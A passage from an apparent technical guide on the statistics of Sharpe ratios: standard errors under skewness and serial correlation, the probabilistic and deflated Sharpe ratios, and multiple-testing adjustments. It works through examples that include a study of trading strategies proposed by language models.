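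For the insurance fund, the skewness term adds 0.95 and the kurtosis term 0.22, so the numerator is 2.17 instead of the 1.03 that normal returns would give. After ten years, the standard error of the fund's annualised Sharpe ratio is 0.47, whereas Lo's formula gives 0.32.

López de Prado writes in *The Sharp Razor* (2017) that the Sharpe ratio overstates the skill of investments with negative skewness and fat tails, and understates it for investments with the opposite features. In later, more careful work, he, Lipton and Zoonekynd hold that the ratio keeps its meaning for any returns with a finite mean and variance, according to Portfolio Optimizer's *The Sharpe Stability Ratio*. The insurance fund's true ratio is 0.23 a month, but a short record without a bad month will show a much higher one.

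### The probabilistic Sharpe ratio and the minimum track record

The probabilistic Sharpe ratio (PSR) turns the estimate and its error into a test against a benchmark $s_0$:

$$\text{PSR}(s_0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat s - s_0}{\text{se}}\right).$$

The probabilistic Sharpe ratio (PSR) equals one minus the p-value of a one-sided test that the true Sharpe ratio is no higher than a benchmark $s_0$. The benchmark can be zero or the market's Sharpe ratio. For the best strategy found in a search, it can be the expected maximum Sharpe ratio, which makes the PSR a deflated Sharpe ratio.

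The name "probabilistic Sharpe ratio" (PSR) makes the statistic easy to misread in the same way as a p-value. The library's PyPI page wrongly describes a PSR of 0.987 as a 98.7% probability that the true ratio exceeds zero, although the library's documentation defines PSR correctly.

Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, introduced the PSR and used it to work out how long a record must be. Writing $V$ for the numerator under the square root above, the minimum track record length is

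$$n_{\min} = V\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}}{\hat s-s_0}\right)^2,$$

where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645 for a 5% test. A monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.5 tested against zero, for example, needs 10.8 months.

An existing record exceeds this minimum exactly when its PSR exceeds 0.95, so quoting both adds no evidence. Nor is the formula a good planning tool if the user enters a lucky backtest's ratio, because the luck that raised the ratio also shortens the required record. (Eleven monthly returns are in any case too few for a normal approximation when returns are skewed.)

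### Serial correlation

Returns that resemble the previous month's contain less information than independent ones. If the correlation between consecutive returns is $\rho$ and fades geometrically at longer gaps, the variance of the sample mean is larger by the factor $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.2$ this is 1.5, so 24 months are worth only 16 independent ones. The full formula in the code of jsharpe (2026) has a factor for each term:

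$$V = \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho} - \frac{1+\rho+\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}\,\gamma_3 s + \frac{1+\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}\cdot\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\,s^2.$$

López de Prado and colleagues say their closed-form approximation for returns that are both non-normal and serially correlated solves a long-standing open problem. But *Testing Sharpe ratio* credits Schmid and Schmidt with already having explicit error formulas for general correlation structures in 2009. It also reports that Christie derived an error formula in 2005 without assuming independence, and that Opdyke later showed it to be identical to Mertens's. That formula has no serial correlation term, so it can't be right for serially correlated returns, because even the variance of their mean differs from $\sigma^2/n$.

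Serial correlation also distorts the annualised ratio itself, as it did for the hedge fund in Lo's sample. With $\rho = 0.2$, the correct multiplier for a monthly ratio is 2.88, so the usual 3.46 overstates the annual ratio by 20%.

### A hedge fund with 24 months of returns

López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, apply these tools to a hedge fund. skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, a guide to implementing the paper, gives the inputs: 24 monthly returns with a mean of 3.6%, a standard deviation of 7.9%, a skewness of −2.448, a kurtosis of 10.164 and a serial correlation of 0.2. The monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.456. The three parts of $V$ are then

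$$1.500 + 1.441 + 0.515 = 3.456,$$

and the standard error is $\sqrt{3.456/24} = 0.379$. Lo's formula gives 0.214. Skewness and kurtosis alone would raise the error to 0.329, and serial correlation accounts for the rest.

The formula for the error contains the Sharpe ratio $s$, for which the user can enter either the benchmark or the observed ratio. Many users never notice this choice, but the PSR against zero depends heavily on it.

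| Assumptions about returns | Error at the benchmark of 0 | PSR | Error at the observed 0.456 | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and independent | 0.204 | 0.987 | 0.214 | 0.983 |
| Skewed and fat-tailed, independent | 0.204 | 0.987 | 0.329 | 0.917 |
| Skewed, fat-tailed and serially correlated | 0.250 | 0.966 | 0.379 | 0.885 |

At the usual 5% level, the fund passes if the error is calculated at the benchmark ratio but fails if it is calculated at the observed ratio. Using the observed ratio also raises the minimum track record from 19.5 months to 45. The jsharpe code and the 2026 paper use the benchmark, while Portfolio Optimizer and *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* use the observed ratio. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* also divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which changes the error by 2% with 24 returns.

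The inputs are uncertain too. A serial correlation estimated from 24 returns has a standard error of about 0.2, so the true value could easily be 0 or 0.4. If the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is calculated at the benchmark, the PSR would be 0.987 with a correlation of 0 and 0.928 with a correlation of 0.4.

If returns were normal, the standard errors of the sample skewness and kurtosis would be about 0.5 and 1.0. *Optimal Dynamic Strategies on Gaussian Returns* (2019) argues that the returns of actual strategies are rarely close to normal. When a rule sets its position in proportion to a signal, its profit is the product of the signal and the market's return. If both are normal and independent, the product has a kurtosis of 9. A single return could account for both the skewness and the kurtosis of the hedge fund's returns. If 23 monthly returns were normal and one was seven standard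 deviations below their mean, the sample would have a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.3.

### Why skewness and kurtosis drop out of a test against zero

The first two rows of the table have the same PSR when the error is taken at the benchmark. Both correction terms contain $s$ as a factor, so they vanish at a benchmark of zero. The example of "accounting for non-Gaussian returns" on PyPI's page also prints 0.987 both before and after the adjustment, with no explanation of why the two values match.

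A Sharpe ratio is zero exactly when the mean return is zero, whatever the standard deviation. Testing whether the ratio is zero is therefore the same as testing whether the mean is zero, and Hentschel argued in March 2026 that such a test concerns only the mean. If the true mean is zero, dividing it by the wrong standard deviation still gives zero. The test is an ordinary t-test of average profit, adjusted for serial correlation if necessary. It can't show that the profit was good for the risk taken. That requires a benchmark above zero, which brings both terms back. Against a monthly ratio of 0.1, the fund's PSR is 0.900 and its minimum track record is 39 months.

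Skewness and kurtosis also affect the power of a test of the Sharpe ratio against zero, because power depends on how the estimate varies when the strategy has skill. If the fund's true monthly ratio were 0.5, the test would fail to detect its skill 41% of the time, compared with 22% if returns were normal and independent.

The standard error for a p-value is better calculated from the benchmark Sharpe ratio, because a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true. A confidence interval describes the plausible values around the estimate, so its standard error is calculated from the observed ratio. For the fund, the 95% interval runs from −0.29 to 1.20 a month.

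Computing the error at the observed ratio is not always the cautious choice, however. If the fund's skewness were +2.448, that error would shrink to 0.155 and the PSR would rise to 0.998, while the PSR with the error at the benchmark would stay at 0.966. In a long history of a strategy without skill, the observed ratio approaches zero and the two versions of the PSR converge. A large gap between them means that the sample is too short for the approximation to be conclusive, and readers should see both figures.

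### Why the correction is often small for daily data

Daily Sharpe ratios are so low that the correction terms usually matter little. With a daily ratio of 0.1, which is 1.6 annualised, a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10,

$$\sqrt{1 + 0.1 + 0.0225} = 1.06,$$

so the error is about 6% larger than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Doubling the history would reduce it by 29%, and a mistake in the number of trials can easily matter more than the whole correction.

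The same strategy measured monthly would have a ratio of 0.46. If its daily returns are independent, adding up 21 of them divides the skewness by √21 and the excess kurtosis by 21, which leaves a skewness of −0.22 and a kurtosis of 3.3. These reductions exactly offset the higher ratio, so the skewness term and the excess-kurtosis part of the other term stay the same. Only Lo's $s^2/2$ grows, which makes the annualised error about 4% larger than with daily data.

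Bailey and López de Prado recommend that funds with negative skewness and fat tails report returns at the highest frequency at which they remain independent and identically distributed. By this calculation, the gain in precision is small and would be about the same if returns were normal. The better reason to report daily returns is that they make it easier to see where the skewness comes from. If the hedge fund's daily returns were independent, their skewness would have to be about −11 to produce its monthly skewness. The monthly skewness therefore probably came from either a crash on a single day or a run of losses, and a run of losses would mean that the daily returns were not independent.

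### Volatility clustering and very heavy tails

Turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days even when nobody can predict the direction of the next move. GARCH(1,1), the standard model of this clustering, updates the variance $h_t$ of the day's return from the previous day's variance and unexpected return $\varepsilon_{t-1}$:

$$h_t = \omega + \alpha\,\varepsilon_{t-1}^2 + \beta\, h_{t-1}.$$

Volatility clustering leaves returns uncorrelated, so in a long sample the estimated mean is as precise as it would be with independent returns. The estimated standard deviation is less precise, because even five years of data may contain only a few turbulent periods. With $\alpha = 0.10$, $\beta = 0.85$ and normal shocks, the kurtosis is 3.8, and clustering multiplies the kurtosis term by about eight. For a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.1, the term rises from 0.007 to 0.057, which raises the standard error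 by less than 3%.

The problems are much larger when the tails are so heavy that the kurtosis is infinite. In this model with normal shocks, that happens when $3\alpha^2 + 2\alpha\beta + \beta^2$ reaches 1. Raising $\beta$ from 0.85 to 0.89 is enough, although the variance remains finite. The standard error formula then has no valid value, but applying it to a sample still produces a number, because sample kurtosis is always finite. With 24 returns, sample kurtosis can't exceed about 22.

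*Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives the error of the Sharpe ratio for GARCH(1,1) returns. It also shows that the usual approximation, a normal error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, requires averages of squared returns to converge at that same rate. The standard deviation is calculated from such an average. If a few extreme days dominate the average however long the history, its error shrinks more slowly and may not be normal.

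If returns have infinite kurtosis but finite variance, a test of the Sharpe ratio against zero remains valid in large samples, because the error in the standard deviation does not matter when the mean is zero. Confidence intervals around a positive ratio and tests against a positive benchmark, including the deflated Sharpe ratio, are no longer valid. If the variance is also infinite, the strategy has no meaningful true Sharpe ratio to estimate, because the sample standard deviation keeps growing as the history gets longer.

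Expected returns may also depend on current risk. KUST Review, the magazine of Khalifa University, where Porcu works, lists this among the market features that the theory must account for. If investors earn more in turbulent periods, volatility clustering makes returns cluster too, and the estimated mean becomes less precise as well.

A finite sample can't prove that the kurtosis is infinite, but an analyst can recompute the sample kurtosis without the most extreme return, and again using only half of the history. If it falls sharply without that return, or keeps rising as the sample grows, the standard error depends on a few days and is not very reliable.

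### A disaster that has not happened yet

Every formula in this section estimates skewness and kurtosis from the sample returns. Suppose the hedge fund's worst month was the seven-standard-deviation loss described above, a loss of about 27%. Without that month, the fund's monthly Sharpe ratio would be about 1.07 instead of 0.456, its skewness would be close to zero, and its PSR would be above 0.9999 with either version of the error. An investor who saw only the other 23 months would have no statistical reason to suspect that the fund could lose so much.

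A worthless fund with nearly the same skewness and kurtosis shows how often this would mislead someone. In 23 months out of 24, on average, the fund's returns have a mean of 1.35% and a standard deviation of 4.6%. In the remaining month it loses 31%, which cancels the gains. About 36% of its 24-month histories contain no crash. Roughly 15% of all its histories have a PSR against zero above 0.95, three times the intended 5%, and almost all of these contain no crash. Computing the standard error at the observed Sharpe ratio hardly helps, because a history without a crash also has unremarkable skewness and kurtosis.

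Longer histories help only if they are long compared with the time between crashes. The jsharpe code can generate artificial returns for testing. In its "severe" setting, each period has a 2% chance of a crash that averages about −6%. At that rate, 62% of 24-period histories contain no crash, and 30% of 60-period histories still contain none.

A steady record can also mislead. Fairfield Sentry, a fund that fed money into Bernard Madoff's fraud, reported a monthly Sharpe ratio of 1.19 between November 1990 and October 2008, compared with 0.19 for the S&P 500. Portfolio Optimizer calculates a PSR of 1 for the fund. The Sharpe Stability Ratio, a newer measure that rewards consistent performance across overlapping periods, is also far higher for the fund than for the index, at 1.55 against 0.37. The reported returns were fictitious, so this differs from an ordinary case of late bad luck, but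 an analyst who had only the return series would have faced the same problem.

An analyst can calculate how much crash risk is compatible with the record. If no crash occurred in $n$ independent months, the monthly crash probability could still be up to about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. For five years that is 5%. At that probability, a strategy that earned 1% in an average month would have a true mean of zero if it lost 19% in each crash. Whether a loss of that size is possible depends on what the strategy holds, how much it borrows and whether it could sell in a panic.

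## Computing and reading the deflated Sharpe ratio

The probabilistic Sharpe ratio (PSR) suits a strategy that nobody selected. For the best of many trials, Bailey and López de Prado raise the benchmark to the expected maximum, which turns the PSR into the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR). Despite its name, the DSR is not a smaller Sharpe ratio. It is a number between 0 and 1, and researchers usually require at least 0.95. In per-period units, the 2014 formula is

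$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\hat s - s_0)\sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3\hat s+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\hat s^2}}\right),$$

$$s_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1{Ne}\right)\right].$$

Besides the winner's Sharpe ratio $\hat s$, the formula needs five inputs: the number of returns $n$, their skewness $\gamma_3$ and kurtosis $\gamma_4$, the variance $V$ of the Sharpe ratios across trials, and the number of independent trials $N$. (The $\gamma$ without a subscript is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, 0.577.)

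The calculation runs in this order:

1. Compute the per-period Sharpe ratio of every trial over the same dates, and the variance of these ratios.
2. Choose $N$ from the trial record.
3. Compute the hurdle $s_0$.
4. Compute the skewness and kurtosis of the winner's returns.
5. Compute the fraction inside $\Phi$, which is a z-score, and look up its normal probability.

With daily data the square root in the denominator is close to 1, so a quick version in annualised units is enough for most purposes:

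$$\text{DSR} \approx \Phi\big((SR - SR_0)\sqrt{y}\big).$$

If the spread of the trials also equals the sampling error, this simplifies further to $\Phi(t - E[\max_N])$, the normal probability of the winner's t-statistic minus the expected maximum for $N$ trials. The seller from the section on trial records offers a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, which gives a t-statistic of 3.35. The DSR is then 0.96 with 10 independent trials, 0.79 with 100, and 0.54 with 1,000.

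### A language model's search with 102 trials

Gençay's *What survives honest evaluation?* (August 2026) gives enough figures to check the calculation. Prompted with a rotating list of twenty ideas, such as momentum and reversal, GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading 453 large US stocks. It built each strategy from a fixed set of price and volume features. The software tested the valid proposals on data from 2017 to 2021, accounting for trading costs, and kept data from 2022 to 2025 out of the search. The final record contained 102 trials.

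The winner was a contrarian rule that combined unusual trading volume with the relative strength index, a measure of how far a price has recently risen or fallen. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts.

The published hurdle is 1.21. For 102 trials the bracket in the formula equals 2.54, so the spread of the trials' Sharpe ratios must have been 1.21/2.54, or about 0.48. Sampling error alone would give 0.45 over five years. The z-score is

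$$(1.69 - 1.21)\times\sqrt5 = 1.07,$$

and the DSR is 0.86, which matches the published value without any adjustment for skewness or kurtosis. Even a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10 would only lower it to 0.84.

The strategy therefore failed. Over the next four years, its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, and it gained 4.7% in total while the equal-weighted portfolio gained 40.8%. Gençay thinks this result justified the caution. The 95% interval for the later ratio runs from −0.80 to 1.14, so a true ratio far above 1 is unlikely, but the strategy could still be either worthless or modestly good.

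### How the number of trials decides the verdict

The 102 trials were not independent. Gençay later repeated searches of this kind and found that about a hundred trials typically had a Kish size of 23 and an eigenvalue count of 6 to 8. Nobody measured either for the August search, so the table shows what its DSR would be if it was equally repetitive, keeping the spread at 0.48 and ignoring skewness and kurtosis.

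| Trials counted | Hurdle | DSR |
|---|---|---|
| 102, the full record | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| 23, the Kish size | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 7, the eigenvalue count | 0.66 | 0.99 |

The strategy passes with up to about 25 independent trials and fails with more. Gençay counts 22 distinct combinations of features among the proposals, which is close to that limit. An eigenvalue count of 7 is probably too low, for the reasons given in the section on trial records, so the 0.99 deserves little weight. The same returns pass if the reader accepts a count of 23 and fail if the reader insists on 102.

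The spread of the trials' Sharpe ratios matters as much. With all 102 trials, the strategy would pass if the spread were 0.38 instead of 0.48. The average Sharpe ratio of the trials could also change the result. The usual formula sets it to zero, although the Python code in *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) accepts another value. Gençay describes most of the candidates as losing money. If costs gave the unskilled trials an average Sharpe ratio of −0.3, for example, their expected maximum would be 0.91 and the DSR 0.96.

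### Slips in the calculation

The worst mistake is entering annualised ratios, as the first section explained. Here it would give a z-score of 17 instead of 1.07. According to the documentation for *deflated_sharpe_ratio* in the Python library fynance, an annualised input makes the DSR "saturate" near 1. If a strategy with an ordinary Sharpe ratio has a DSR of 1.000, the first thing to check is the units.

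The same function also makes it easy to set the hurdle too high, because its default variance across trials is 1.0 in per-period units. With daily data and 102 trials, that gives a hurdle of 2.54 per day, or 40 annualised, which no real strategy would clear. By comparison, the sampling variance of a daily Sharpe ratio estimated from five years of returns is about 1/1,260. Annualising the hurdle for display after computing it, as the 2018 code does, is harmless because the hurdle is proportional to the spread across trials.

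Using excess kurtosis in place of kurtosis is a common mistake but a much smaller one. At a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.1, it reduces the variance in the denominator by less than 1%. For the previous section's hedge fund with 24 monthly returns, it would reduce the standard error by 3% if the returns are treated as serially independent. *Unanimously Bullish* avoids the ambiguity by stating that its kurtosis equals 3 for a normal distribution. It calculates the Sharpe ratio per trade instead of per day, so its $n$ is the number of trades. Trades that are open at the same time share market moves, and counting them as independent would push the DSR too close to 0 or 1.

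Counting only the versions shown in a paper can turn a failing DSR into a passing one. Gençay's results table for the search lists five strategies, including the benchmarks. With $N = 5$ and the same spread, the DSR would be 0.99. *Unanimously Bullish* documents eight variants, but the true number was not recorded, so the paper also calculates the DSR for larger counts.

With only one trial, the researcher should calculate the PSR, because the threshold formula gives $\Phi^{-1}(0)$, which is minus infinity, when $N = 1$. Gençay writes that the threshold reduces to the ordinary benchmark in this case, which is the sensible convention but does not follow from the formula. The jsharpe function for the expected maximum has no exception for a single trial. An example in its documentation compares the results for one trial and ten trials, and the comparison comes out as expected only because minus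 infinity is less than any finite number.

### How often an unskilled search passes

A test at the 5% level should pass 5% of searches in which no trial has skill, but the 2014 DSR passes far fewer. Suppose a search has 100 independent trials without skill, and the spread of their Sharpe ratios equals the sampling error. The expected maximum is 2.53 standard errors, and a DSR above 0.95 requires the best trial to be another 1.645 above that, or about 4.18 in total. A single unskilled trial has about a 1 in 67,000 chance of reaching this level, so the best of 100 reaches it in about 0.15% of searches.

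The cause is that the standard error in the denominator is that of a single Sharpe ratio. In these units, one trial chosen in advance has a standard deviation of 1, but the best of 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.43. The best varies less from search to search because when one trial is unlucky, another takes its place. The formula uses the wider error of a single trial to judge how far the winner is above the expected maximum, so almost no lucky winner is far enough above it to pass. About two thirds of lucky winners have a DSR between 0.33 and 0.65, whereas one minus a valid p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

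The DSR does have the correct error rate as a test of whether a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds the hurdle, which is the best score expected from luck alone in the search. If a researcher chose one strategy in advance, and its true ratio equalled the hurdle, it would pass 5% of the time. In Gençay's case, the DSR tests whether the true ratio is above 1.21, which is a much stronger claim than saying the strategy has some skill. In the later paper, Gençay acknowledges that a hurdle of this kind doesn't control a formal error rate.

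This strictness causes good strategies to fail. Over five years, a strategy among 100 trials needs an observed Sharpe ratio of 1.87 to reach a DSR of 0.95. A strategy with an excellent true ratio of 1.5 would reach that threshold only 21% of the time.

To get a 5% false positive rate from the 2014 formula, a researcher needs a threshold below 0.95 that depends on the number of trials. For independent trials whose Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation equal to their sampling error, the correct threshold is 0.84 with 10 trials, 0.77 with 100 and 0.74 with 1,000. These thresholds are only as reliable as the trial count and standard deviation used to calculate them.

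### The 2026 version

The March 2026 revision of *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, changed the denominator of the DSR. According to the list of equations on skills.sh, the new DSR divides by the standard deviation of the maximum Sharpe ratio instead of the standard error of one Sharpe ratio. The code in jsharpe makes the same correction by multiplying the variance of one Sharpe ratio by the variance of the largest of $K$ standard normal scores. For 100 trials, the variance of the largest score is 0.18, and its square root is the 0.43 above.

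| Independent unskilled trials | z-score needed, 2014 | Searches that pass, 2014 | z-score needed, 2026 | Searches that pass, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.22 | 0.6% | 2.54 | 5.4% |
| 100 | 4.18 | 0.15% | 3.24 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 4.90 | 0.05% | 3.83 | 6.1% |

The new version comes close to the intended 5%. It passes slightly too many searches because the distribution of the maximum has a longer right tail than the normal distribution used to look up the probability. It also detects real skill more often, and the strategy with a true ratio of 1.5 now passes about 55% of the time.

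Under the 2026 formula, the z-score for Gençay's winner rises from 1.07 to about 2.5 and the DSR from 0.86 to 0.99, even with the full count of 102. The strategy therefore passes, although it failed under the 2014 formula. It also passes with a Bonferroni adjustment, which the next section explains. Its poor later record is a reason not to treat either score as decisive, but it doesn't show that the newer formula is wrong, since a 5% test will sometimes pass a lucky strategy and a good one can have four bad years.

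Because the 2014 formula is too strict, it gives some protection against bad inputs. The 2026 formula removes this protection. Suppose a researcher underestimates the spread by 20% in a search with 100 unskilled trials, perhaps because the record contains many near-copies of an average strategy. The chance of a false pass rises to 1.2% with the 2014 formula, still well below 5%, but to 27% with the version in jsharpe. The newer formula is better for a researcher with a complete trial record and a defensible count. Someone who has only a rough guess at the search's history is safer with the older formula, or with the newer one calculated for a range of counts and spreads.

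Software can also make DSR values disagree. A second function in jsharpe, meant to give the variance of the maximum directly, multiplies the variance of one Sharpe ratio by $1+\ln K$. This factor grows with the number of trials, while the true variance of the maximum shrinks. Using it for Gençay's winner would give a DSR of about 0.67. The library's function for the largest of several correlated scores multiplies the expected maximum by $1-\rho$, but the equation in its documentation implies $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.5, this error makes the expected maximum 29% too low. A report that quotes a DSR should therefore name the version of the formula as well as the inputs.

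### A leak with a perfect score

*What survives honest evaluation?* also tests whether the DSR can catch leakage. Gençay planted a strategy that used each stock's next-day return, a strategy the language model could not have built from its menu. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 afterwards, and its DSR was 1.00, so the DSR did not catch the leakage.

No correction for the number of trials could have rejected a Sharpe ratio of 34.7. Over five years, the best of a set of unskilled trials would average that high only if the number of trials had more than 1,300 digits. Gençay presents the example as deliberately extreme and suggests that anyone who sees a two-digit Sharpe ratio should suspect the data. Smaller leaks are harder to notice because the results look plausible. For example, if a leak raised a worthless strategy's five-year Sharpe ratio to 2, the strategy would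 also pass the 2014 formula with 100 trials.

### Two searches with opposite PBOs

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was 0.01 for the search that produced the 1.69, but the winner then lost almost all of its advantage. Gençay explains that the PBO measures only whether the winner keeps its high rank, which it did among candidates that were mostly losing money.

In another experiment, the language model searched for strategies on 39 exchange-traded funds covering stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies. The record contained 20 trials, and the PBO was 0.80. The model's best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.37 from 2007 to 2016 and −0.23 from 2017 to 2025, when it lost 21%. Gençay counts this as a failure that the PBO predicted. The prediction was correct, but it is weak evidence for the method because the difference between the two Sharpe ratios is only 1.3 standard errors and,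 as Gençay admits, a PBO from about 20 candidates is coarse. In the other search, the strategy also did badly, despite a very low PBO.

A search of 100 candidates with another model, Claude Sonnet 5, was more varied, with 39 combinations of features. Its best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44, a DSR of 0.18 and a PBO of 0.51, about what a search through noise would give. That strategy lost 29% in the later period.

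In five shorter searches with GPT-4.1, each with 18 trials, the chosen strategies all traded on jumps in volatility and had DSRs between 0.15 and 0.29. All five later made money, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, so a low DSR didn't mean that the strategy would lose money. These results are not independent, because three of the strategies were nearly identical and all five covered the same years. The strategies gained 26% to 33%, less than the 40.8% from holding the stocks in equal amounts.

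### Why the passive benchmarks passed

Gençay included passive investments to check that the tests could accept an investment. In the experiment with 39 funds, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 over the later nine years (95% interval 0.24 to 1.53). An equal-weighted portfolio of all 39 funds had a ratio of 0.71 (0.07 to 1.46). Both passed this test on later data, which is not a DSR, because their intervals excluded zero.

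The DSR describes a strategy together with the search that selected it, so the DSRs of two strategies from different searches are not comparable. The equal-weighted stock portfolio, for example, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.15 from 2017 to 2021. Its DSR was 0.99 in the experiment with the planted leak, 0.97 in a comparison with nine trials and 0.45 against the hurdle from the language model's 102 trials, although its returns were the same each time. Nobody had picked this portfolio for its score, so the appropriate figure is its PSR of 0.99.

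The same logic applied to a trading system that Gençay already used in practice. He tested it on gold as a single trial, and it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.33 and a PSR of 0.85 from 2007 to 2016. Over the next nine years it lost 13% while gold gained 257%. Counting this as one trial is right only if nobody had adjusted the system's rules after seeing how they performed on those gold prices.

Passive investments pass these tests because the tests compare them with cash, and stocks rose. A strategy that mostly holds the market would pass for the same reason. To find out whether it adds anything to the benchmark's return, the researcher should subtract that return from every trial before calculating the DSR.

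Subtracting the benchmark's returns can also reveal skill that market movements hide. In the data of *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026), the standard deviation of daily returns was 2.08% for the benchmark and 0.7% for the part specific to each strategy. The combined standard deviation is about 2.2%, so a strategy's own gain is about three times smaller relative to the noise in total returns than to the noise in returns above the benchmark. Every candidate, even the one with planted skill, failed the paper's tests on total returns, which included a DSR with a count of 40 trials.

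### Limits of the evidence from these searches

Gençay, the only author, built the search software, chose the tests and supplied one of the strategies. He published the evaluation code and search records, so others can check the calculations, but nobody else had designed or repeated the experiments. The language models were GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in the main searches they could choose only from price and volume features. The results may not carry over to newer models or richer data.

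The stock list is also biased towards companies that survived. Apart from eight stocks that left the market during the sample, it contains only companies from a current list. Gençay argues that this bias makes the active strategies look better, so their failure is more convincing. This is plausible for the winning contrarian rule, which buys stocks after a fall and so does better when the list leaves out most of the companies that never recovered. The direction of the bias is less clear for strategies that also sell stocks short, because they could have profited from the missing companies that collapsed.

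The four-year test period is also short. The estimated Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 0.5, so a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 would usually fail to show a result clearly above zero. The study is good evidence that a high backtest result from a language model's search can disappear, and that the DSR doesn't detect leakage. It can't measure how often the DSR rejects strategies with real skill, because Gençay planted only a leaking strategy.

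### Misreadings of the score

A DSR of 0.40 means that the observed Sharpe ratio is a quarter of a standard error below the hurdle, which is usually well above zero. The DSR is often mistaken for the probability that a strategy is real. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019), for example, interprets a DSR as a 40% chance that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above zero, which is wrong about both the probability and the benchmark. With 100 trials over five years, and a spread in Sharpe ratios across trials equal to the sampling error, a strategy with a DSR of 0.40 would have a Sharpe ratio of 1.02 and a PSR against zero of 0.99.

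The fynance documentation makes a similar mistake when it defines the DSR as "the probability the edge survives the multiple testing". Like a p-value, the DSR can't give that probability, which also depends on how common skilled strategies are among the candidates.

Graziano is more careful with the DSR of 0.42 for the best of his 901 PepsiCo and Coca-Cola policies. He concludes that the backtest gives limited evidence of an edge, but that this does not prove there is none. Even 0.42 may be too high, because his hurdle was low. A DSR just under 0.5 means that the hurdle was only slightly above the policy's own Sharpe ratio of 0.28, whereas for 901 independent policies over six years, sampling error alone would put it at about 1.3. His policies all traded the same two shares and differed only in their thresholds, so their Sharpe ratios were close together, which lowered the hurdle.

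The DSR also doesn't forecast a return. In Gençay's search, the winner's Sharpe ratio exceeds the hurdle by 0.48, but that difference is only the numerator of the test statistic. The shrinkage formula from the section on selection bias gives a better forecast. The variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios was 0.48², or about 0.23, and sampling error accounts for 0.20 of it. Real differences between the strategies account for the remaining 12% or so, so the winner's expected true ratio is 12% of 1.69, or about 0.2. The later result of 0.18 is very close, but its standard error is 0.5, so the agreement is partly luck. The forecast also assumes that the trials' average Sharpe ratio was zero, and it would be lower if most of them really were losing strategies.

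A strategy with a higher DSR can have a lower expected return for the same risk, because the DSR also rises with the length of the history. With 100 independent trials, a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 over 50 years of data is enough to pass under the 2014 formula, while a ratio of 1.8 over five years is too low.

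## Adjusted p-values, hurdles and the chance that a discovery is false

The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) raises the benchmark that a winning strategy has to beat. An older approach leaves the benchmark at zero and instead raises the p-value to account for the other tests. This approach needs only the trials' p-values, and each version of it limits a stated error rate.

### Three adjustments on one list

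Suppose a researcher tests five strategies and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.0170, 0.0172 and 0.30. Four of them are significant at the 5% level when each is tested alone.

The Bonferroni adjustment multiplies every p-value by the number of tests $M$ and caps the result at 1. An adjusted p-value is below 0.05 when the original is below 0.05/$M$, which has a 0.05/$M$ chance of happening for a worthless strategy. The chance that it happens for any of $M$ worthless strategies is therefore at most 5%, however the tests are correlated.

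Holm's adjustment starts from the smallest p-value and multiplies it by 5, the next by 4, and so on. No adjusted value may be lower than the one before it:

$$p^{\text{Holm}}_{(i)} = \max_{j\le i}\,(M-j+1)\,p_{(j)}.$$

The multiplier can fall because, if the top strategy is real, only four others could still be worthless. If it isn't real, accepting it was already a false discovery, and any further false discoveries don't change the familywise error rate. Holm therefore gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never accepts fewer strategies.

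The Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli adjustment (BHY) limits the false discovery rate instead. It multiplies the $i$-th smallest p-value by

$$\frac{M\,c(M)}{i}, \qquad c(M) = 1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1M,$$

and works up from the bottom of the list, so that no adjusted value exceeds that of a weaker strategy. For five tests $c(M)$ is 2.28.

| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | BHY |
|---|---|---|---|
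| 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| 0.0170 | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| 0.0172 | 0.086 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

At the 5% level, Bonferroni accepts one strategy, Holm two and BHY four. But BHY gives the best strategy a higher adjusted p-value than Bonferroni does. It multiplies the smallest p-value by $M\,c(M)$, which is 519 for 100 trials, and the result is reduced only if other p-values are also small. BHY therefore doesn't help someone who plans to trade only the best strategy from a search through noise. The original Benjamini–Hochberg method leaves out $c(M)$ and is valid if the tests are independent or positively dependent. It would give each of the four leading strategies an adjusted p-value of about 0.02.

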